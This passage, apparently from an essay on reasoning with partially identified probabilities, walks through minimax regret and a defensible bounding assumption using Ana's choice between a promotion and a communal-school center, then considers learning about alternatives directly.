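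Acting only when every value in the range leads to the same decision is the safest approach, but it often gives no answer. Koch and colleagues note that this problem tends to grow with the number of options.

Regret here means how much more likely a choice is to be mistaken than the better alternative. In the lottery case, if the true probability is 100%, taking the promotion is certainly a mistake, so its regret is 100 percentage points. If the true probability is 33%, choosing the center is a mistake with probability 67%, compared with 33% for the promotion, so its regret is 33 points. The center therefore has the smaller worst-case regret. This rule always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on a population that nobody finds plausible. In this case, the probability is 100% only if communal schooling turns 40% of all children against the value.

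Ana can do better with an assumption she is willing to defend. If communal schooling turns at most one child in ten against the value, her probability after the lottery is at most (0.2 + 0.1)/0.6, or 50%, so the promotion is at least as good a choice. She doesn't have to assume that the school turns nobody against it. Teachers and former pupils could argue about whether one in ten is realistic, even though the trial can't settle it.

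Ana could also drop the question about her childhood and instead read about the trial, talk to people who went to communal schools, volunteer at the center for a month, and then choose what she endorses. This requires no cross-world assumption. Her ordinary school shaped the standards she would be using, but a communal school would have shaped the other standards too, and she has no reason to defer to them unless she thinks communal schools form values better. If her reason is that her own school taught her too little about community life, she can learn about it now. Mira has had fewer chances to compare lives, so her present preference is weaker evidence of what she would endorse after trying the alternatives.
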